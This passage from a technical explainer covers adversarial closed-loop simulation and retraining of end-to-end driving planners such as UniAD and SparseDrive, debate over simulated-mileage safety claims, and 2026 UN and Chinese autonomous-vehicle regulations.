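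An engineer can therefore repeat the counterexample in a more detailed simulator, and then on a test track with dummy vehicles and pedestrians. According to guidance from the University of York, some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, because simulation is better at checking how a system responds to known dangers than to unknown ones. The Autoware test mentioned earlier was a compromise, in which a real car drove on a track with simulated traffic.

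### A platform with generated camera images

An *end-to-end* driving model uses a single network to plan a path from camera images, so it needs realistic images, not just a list of positions. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-loop platform that supplies these images. A traffic simulator moves the vehicles, and an image generator turns their positions and the lane markings into camera views. The driving model plans a path from those views, and the simulator moves the car along it.

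Each test has two parts. In the first, the other traffic replays a recording while the platform records how the model drives. A motion predictor then proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle, and the platform picks the path that scores best on how likely it is, how smooth it is and how soon it hits the model's recorded path. The vehicle follows that path in the second part. Geng and colleagues tested two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, on 500 recorded traffic segments.

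| Measure | UniAD: ordinary traffic, then with adversary | VAD: ordinary traffic, then with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No-collision score | 0.89, then 0.55 | 0.85, then 0.57 |
| Progress score | 0.75, then 0.74 | 0.74, then 0.71 |
| PDMS (the combined score from NAVSIM) | 0.72, then 0.43 | 0.67, then 0.45 |
| Segments completed | 87%, then 40% | 81%, then 41% |

The models' progress scores hardly fell, so the drop in PDMS came mainly from collisions. It is less clear how many of these collisions were the models' fault. The adversary's score rewards early collisions and does not check whether the car could have avoided them. The models also received new images only twice a second, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres between images.

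The generated images are another possible cause. UniAD scored 37.9 for detecting objects on real images and 18.5 on the generated ones, compared with 14.5 and 16.4 on images from two earlier generators. Its score for recognising the drivable area fell much less, from 69.2 on real images to 63.1 on the generated ones. Geng and colleagues describe the gap as minimal on most measures, which is fair for the road layout but not for the vehicles.

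They attribute the crashes to the adversary rather than to image quality, partly because the images in one example look almost real. The comparison supports this to some extent, because the models also used generated images in ordinary traffic and mostly coped. But a failure to detect a vehicle that would often be harmless in ordinary traffic will cause a crash when that vehicle is heading straight for the car. To separate the two explanations, an engineer would have to check whether the model had detected the adversary before each crash.

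### Retraining on collision courses

If a line of code caused the failure, a developer can correct it. A neural network has no such line, so developers usually repair it by training it on examples of the right response. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few emergencies, and *CriticalScenes*, published in November 2026, describes a method for creating emergency scenarios.

It starts from a recorded scene and reconstructs it as a three-dimensional model in which each vehicle can move separately. It then works as follows:

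1. It picks a point that the recorded car will reach in 5 to 15 seconds.
2. It searches for a path that brings another vehicle to that point at the same moment, at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour. It can also use a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The recorded path now ends in a collision.
3. It works out an escape for the ego vehicle, which either swerves and rejoins its route or brakes to a stop. It rejects a moving head-on threat if the car has no way to steer around it.
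4. It renders the camera views along the escape path, uses a diffusion model to repair flaws in the images, and discards bad results.

Each training example therefore contains a danger and a way to avoid it. From 53 source scenes, the method attempted 1,060 interactions and found workable threats for 979. The researchers selected 259 of these for rendering and kept 188. They also tested whether two driving models could detect the added vehicle. The models detected it in 95% to 96% of unobstructed views between 5 and 35 metres, but in only 65% to 72% of those beyond 25 metres.

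The researchers retrained UniAD and another end-to-end model, SparseDrive, on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They then ran each version of both models 2,000 times on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that uses different rendering software. The table gives the collision rates.

| Type of threat | UniAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 90.2% → 94.0% | 69.0% → 50.6% |
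| Stationary | 33.1% → 23.1% | 56.3% → 19.7% |
| From the side | 76.8% → 78.4% | 32.8% → 14.4% |
| Overall | 66.7% → 65.2% | 52.7% → 28.2% |

SparseDrive improved a great deal, but UniAD's overall change of 1.5 percentage points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. In the open-loop test, however, the average distance between UniAD's path and the reference escape path after three seconds fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0. An engineer who looked only at that test would have concluded that the repair had worked.

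SparseDrive chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths, and the researchers added nine evasive paths to the original 18. Adding them without retraining made the model slightly worse, with a collision rate of 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training examples. The researchers suggest that the added paths helped SparseDrive learn from those examples, but they did not test this.

NeuroNCAP was not a completely independent test. The researchers used the version of SparseDrive from the second of five rounds of training because closed-loop performance peaked there. If they measured that performance on NeuroNCAP, as seems likely, the 28.2% is a little optimistic, but a choice among five versions could hardly account for a fall of 24 points. The benchmark's threats also resemble the ones in training, so the result is weak evidence of how SparseDrive would handle pedestrians, for example,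 or a lorry that closes a gap on a slip road.

### Whether the repaired planner became more cautious

A planner can learn to avoid these collisions by braking or swerving whenever another vehicle comes near. This is a real possibility here because nearly half of the training frames came from scenes in which a collision was imminent (3,789 frames from generated emergencies and 4,031 from ordinary driving).

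*CriticalScenes* did not measure whether this happened, and reports neither closed-loop progress nor a count of needless stops. The nearest evidence is an open-loop test on ordinary scenes. In that test, SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its collision rate at that point rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. The increase in distance shows that its ordinary driving changed, but not whether the planner slowed down, sped up or moved sideways. UniAD's error stayed about the same.

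A fairly small experiment would settle the question. The same software could send the added vehicle past the conflict point a few seconds earlier or later, so that the car can safely continue. Running the old and new planners on those scenes, and on ordinary ones, would show how much the repair had reduced the car's progress. This is the wider-gap comparison from the search for over-caution, with the old planner as an extra baseline.

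The engineer also has to run the safety search again, because adversaries tend to exploit the behaviour of one controller. A repaired planner may pass every old counterexample and still fail in a slightly different scenario. Retraining can also make closed-loop crashes slightly more common, as it did for DiffusionDrive.

### What simulated miles can support

A repair deals with one failure, but a developer who wants to put cars on the road has to argue that few serious failures remain. Some developers cite the distance they have driven in simulation as evidence. *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an October interview with Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, mentions American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis dismissed such claims as technically meaningless.

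Sifakis wants developers to relate simulated miles to real ones and to state the weather, the roads and the vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, Sifakis objects that nobody has a theory of *coverage* for driving, a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation, and argues that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. An engineer can check each of a car's about 15 basic manoeuvres separately, but the combinations also need checking. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, before varying the speeds or the traffic.

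The accident-free total is also suspicious because, at the rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles in the Waymo study cited earlier, 10 billion miles would include about 12,800 crashes. A realistic simulator would include the other drivers who cause many real crashes. If the claim is accurate, the simulated traffic was probably much easier than real traffic, or the developer counted only some kinds of accident.

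The developers' best case rests on tests against a reference driver, like those Kusano and colleagues describe for Waymo. A developer can then check the resulting predictions against the fleet's crash record. That comparison would probably reveal if the simulations were badly wrong about common crashes. This is much stronger evidence than simulated mileage, but it is weakest for very rare crashes and for software that has just changed.

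Sifakis also asks for more than coverage provides in ordinary software, where a typical measure is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Executing every statement doesn't prove a program correct, because a statement may work for one value and fail for another. But unlike a mileage total, statement coverage at least shows which parts nobody has tested.

The study of eight autopilots by Li, Sifakis and colleagues shows how difficult it would be to develop a theory for driving, because most of the autopilots sometimes failed a test that was easier than one they had passed. Sifakis also has a stake in the debate, as he has been chief scientific adviser since June to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

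### What regulators accept

Regulators have set rules without waiting for a theory of coverage. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual tools are credible. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human.

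The rules centre on a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. A simulated result is therefore one part of an argument that an assessor must find convincing.

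*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London, reports that the draft required manufacturers to document their simulator's limitations, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft did not fix a level of realism, but it required better simulation where the risks are greater. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, and the title overstates the law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country has to bring the global technical regulation into its own rules and may adopt only parts of it. A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, is still pending and will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

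China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, applies from 1 July 2027 to cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves, including those that still need a driver ready to take over. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Regulators assess manufacturers' safety procedures and review their documents, and independent testing organisations then run confirmatory tests of all three kinds. China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

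Sifakis prefers the Chinese approach to the American practice of letting manufacturers publish their own statistics. Independent tests make it harder to select only favourable results, but they do not supply the missing theory of coverage, because testers must still choose a limited number of scenarios.

One proposed wording for the UN rules, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, would let an assessor ask for variations on the manufacturer's scenarios, with different starting conditions or parameter ranges. This would be a small independent search for counterexamples, and a controller tuned to a known list of tests might well fail it. The variations would have to stay within what the simulation tools can do, so an assessor could not use them to find failures that the simulator cannot reproduce.
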